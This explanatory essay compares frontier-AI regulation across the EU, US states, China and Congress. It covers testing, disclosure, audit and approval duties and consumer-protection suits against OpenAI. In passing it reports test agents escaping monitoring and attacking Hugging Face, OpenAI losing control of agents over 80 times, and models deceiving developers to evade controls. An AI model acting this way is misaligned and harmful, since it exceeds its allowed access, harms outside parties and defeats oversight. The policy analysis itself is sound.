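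Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do it, if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". Under Article 93, it can then order the company to reduce a risk, or it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a company that refuses access, ignores an order or breaches Article 55 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no company has to give the Commission its model before release, or wait for an answer before releasing it.

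In May 2026, before it had these powers, the Commission was relying on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement on access. On 29 August, less than a month after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these are legally binding, and that the office can move on to its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and asked about copyright and training data.

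In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had been reporting incidents, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was because the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, even a duty to report backed by fines will miss some incidents, because a company can only report what its monitoring catches.

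### Three American states: mostly a duty to publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies in full to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns over $500 million a year, counting its affiliates. The developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

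SB 53 makes it a legal duty for a company to "comply with" its own policy, but it does not name a test or set a passing score. A company that ignores its policy now risks a lawsuit in California, whereas under the Seoul commitments it risked embarrassment.

Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly but does little to stop a company from doing so openly. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would probably comply, because the company explained it. xAI removed specific danger thresholds in 2025 without a clear explanation, which would probably break the law today.

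The law also settles one argument about what "release" means. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A limited release to fifty customers therefore triggers the duty to publish.

California's legislature had tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes as imposing safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would also have gone further, by banning a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped that ban and follows California's law closely. It gives companies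 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California normally gives 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records can compare what a company published with what it did, which readers of a system card can't do. That makes audits a bigger step than another disclosure rule would be.

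### Approval in China, and a reporting duty that America dropped

China comes closest to a system of approval. Article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Formally this is only a filing, but in practice companies wait for the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to accept the filing before they launch the service. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

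The assessment mainly covers content. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of the sampled answers to be acceptable. Many of the risks on its list concern politics, discrimination or commercial wrongdoing. A chatbot could pass these tests and still be good at breaking into computer networks, so the strictest of the five duties doesn't necessarily come with the most relevant tests. The measures also leave out models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

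The United States had a narrower legal duty for less than 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order did not require them to hand over a model or delay a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which shows that a duty based on an executive order can end as easily as a voluntary agreement.

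### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 and later split it into several bills. Obernolte introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require model cards, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

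The June draft had more detail, though the bill may differ from it. Before releasing a model, companies with over $500 million in revenue would have to disclose the risks they had assessed, the results and their response. An auditor with full access to records, staff and systems would examine each company every six months. CAISI would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day.

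In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Supporters want one national standard instead of fifty. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called restricting the states "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The draft's audit requirements would also expire after three years, so the states might get their powers back just as the federal duties ended.

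Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. There is no public sign that either has taken place.

Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and provide whatever the department asked for, which could include the weights. The bill would ban anyone from deploying such a model without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent it to the commerce committee. Any bill that hasn't become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

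Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make taking part in the tests a condition of release. This resembles a licensing scheme, but a company that cooperated fully would meet the condition even if its model got a terrible result.

| Duty | Laws | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| To test | EU AI Act; China's measures for public services | Hawley–Blumenthal, through a government programme |
| To publish | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 | FRONTIER Act |
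| To submit to outside audit | Illinois from 2028; the EU's voluntary code expects outside evaluators | FRONTIER Act |
| To give government access | EU AI Act, when the Commission demands it | Hawley–Blumenthal |
| To wait for approval | China, in practice | Neither |

### When a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

A company can also be liable for statements it makes voluntarily. Consumer-protection laws prohibit misleading statements, so a company that advertises careful testing may be liable if its testing is careless.

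California is trying this against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. California argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it was ignoring its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's voluntary statements are therefore part of the case against it. The nuisance claim does not depend on those statements. California argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone with a computer on the internet, and that this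 danger outweighs the social value of the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

SB 53's definitions may help explain why Bonta relied on older laws. Most incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report involve death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a prosecutor could spend years arguing about.

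The complaint's most striking claim is that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI supplied that number, which doesn't mean 80 cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He also denied that the company had stonewalled the investigation. No court has ruled on these claims.

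California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two named OpenAI entities $400,000 in total, which is trivial for such a company. But courts can instead count each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, at $1,250 for each one about its pelvic mesh implants. Estimates of what OpenAI could owe are therefore almost meaningless until a judge decides what counts as a violation.

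Money may not be the lawsuit's main result. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

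Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June under laws including the state's deceptive-practices statute, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). He later sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it has third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted the injunction, OpenAI would face something like a legal duty to undergo outside audits, without any legislature having passed one.

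The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry rests on similar law. The FTC enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts" in business, and in September it confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It then subpoenaed those two for documents about incidents and safeguards and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, because the FTC would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. When the agency confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found a violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

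The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. That could be difficult because a student choosing a chatbot has probably never thought about how its maker isolates test agents, though a bank buying the same model might have asked. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

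SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, whether or not customers cared about the statement. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company could be liable for claiming to have fixed a dangerous jailbreak when it knew it hadn't, but it would not be liable if it honestly and reasonably believed the fix worked, even if the fix turned out to be useless.

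All these laws work better against false descriptions than against broken promises. The statement "We tested this model for biological risk" is true or false on the day the company publishes it. But a promise such as "We will give the government early access" is about the future, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the company never meant it or kept advertising it after it stopped giving access. The laws against deception also give companies a reason not to discuss their testing, since a company that says nothing about it can't mislead anyone. SB 53 partly fixes this by listing what a framework must cover, so large developers have to make some claims that others can hold them to.

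### One faulty model under each regime

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model worldwide on 1 March 2027. It used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model and will keep the weights private. On 19 February, a government tester finds a universal jailbreak that makes the model give detailed help with biological weapons. Engineers write a patch by 26 February, but nobody outside the company has tried to break it.

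As far as their public terms show, the American access agreements allow the company to launch on time. The June 2026 executive order doesn't change that, because it is voluntary and its threshold covers only hacking.

In California, the company has to publish its summary of risks and results by launch day. It can redact details that would endanger the public, so the summary needn't explain how the jailbreak worked. The company's own framework determines whether it can launch. If the company promised in its framework that outsiders will check every serious repair, launching without a check is a violation. If it promised only to "consider" outside testing, a brief discussion is enough to comply. New York's law adds almost nothing, since a jailbreak found in testing, with no harm done, probably isn't an incident that the company has to report. Illinois's audits won't start for at least ten months.

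The EU's rules are the most demanding the company has to follow. The company must mitigate the risk, and if it signed the code, it must also explain to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An untested patch is a poor basis for that explanation. But the company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and it can launch without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office is unconvinced, it can ask questions, demand access, and eventually restrict the model, though Europeans may have been using it for months by then.

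China's regulator could refuse the filing and keep the service from launching, although its tests might not cover this fault. Biden's order would have given the US government the test results without changing the launch date.

If the FRONTIER Act kept the June draft's terms, the company would have to disclose the assessed risk and its response before launch, but an auditor might not arrive for months. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the patched model and test it, but the model wouldn't have to pass before release. Anthropic's proposal from June could most clearly stop this launch, because it would let an agency act if the evaluator had too little time to do the job properly.

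None of the existing laws gives the tester who found the jailbreak a right to check the patch. Such a right would be much narrower than a general power of approval. A law could give the tester five working days with the final version and then let the company launch regardless of the result, provided it published the tester's verdict. In this example, the check would delay the release by a few days.

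Whether the company would obey also depends on the penalty. Its size, and whether it grows each day, can matter as much as which duty the law imposes. If the new model raises the company's revenue by 1%, each day of delay costs about $550,000, and a 30-day delay costs about $16.4 million. A single $1 million fine in California is less than the cost of two days of delay. The draft federal penalty of $1 million a day would reach $30 million over the same month, so waiting would be cheaper if the company was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so a company that cared only about money would wait if it thought the chance of that fine was more than about 2.7%.

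### What the objections get right

The cost objection is weak for the largest companies. Two $2 million audits a year would take 0.8% of revenue at a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.02% at the company in the example. Conflicting rules could cost more than the audits, which is the best argument for a national law. New York reduced that problem by copying California. Bonta, who is suing under state law, also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large models, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He has opposed federal attempts to block state laws, so he evidently wants both state and federal regulation.

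A legal duty would delay releases mainly if it made companies wait for approval. Companies already write system cards, and releases don't have to wait for a six-monthly audit. But an audit on a fixed schedule may come too late to affect a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, so an auditor who visited in June and December would have missed all three launches. The auditor could still check whether the company had followed its own procedures, but couldn't stop a bad release.

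The complaint that agencies are too weak is better supported. By early November, three months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission was still requesting information, which Virkkunen described as always the first step. The Commission has the right to test models itself, but etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is still building the secure environments it needs to do so. The June draft in Congress would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. That would help a great deal, but only if Congress also appropriated the money. Still, an understaffed agency with a legal right to answers is in a stronger position than the Commission was in May, when its access depended on Anthropic's consent.

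Companies can also try to avoid being covered by a law by keeping a model off the European market, training it with slightly less computing power than the threshold, or using it only internally. California counts affiliates' revenue, which prevents the simplest trick of moving a model into a small subsidiary. Leaving Europe would mean giving up a very large market to avoid a report and some tests. Internal use is harder to deal with. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default, but a dangerous model could cause harm between two summaries.

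The recall power in Article 93 is much less useful for open models, because it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Both the EU and California still impose duties before release on large developers of open models. But a foreign developer with modest revenue may fall below California's threshold. A company with no staff or assets in Europe or America also has little reason to fear a fine from either, even though Americans could have its model on their laptops within an hour of release.
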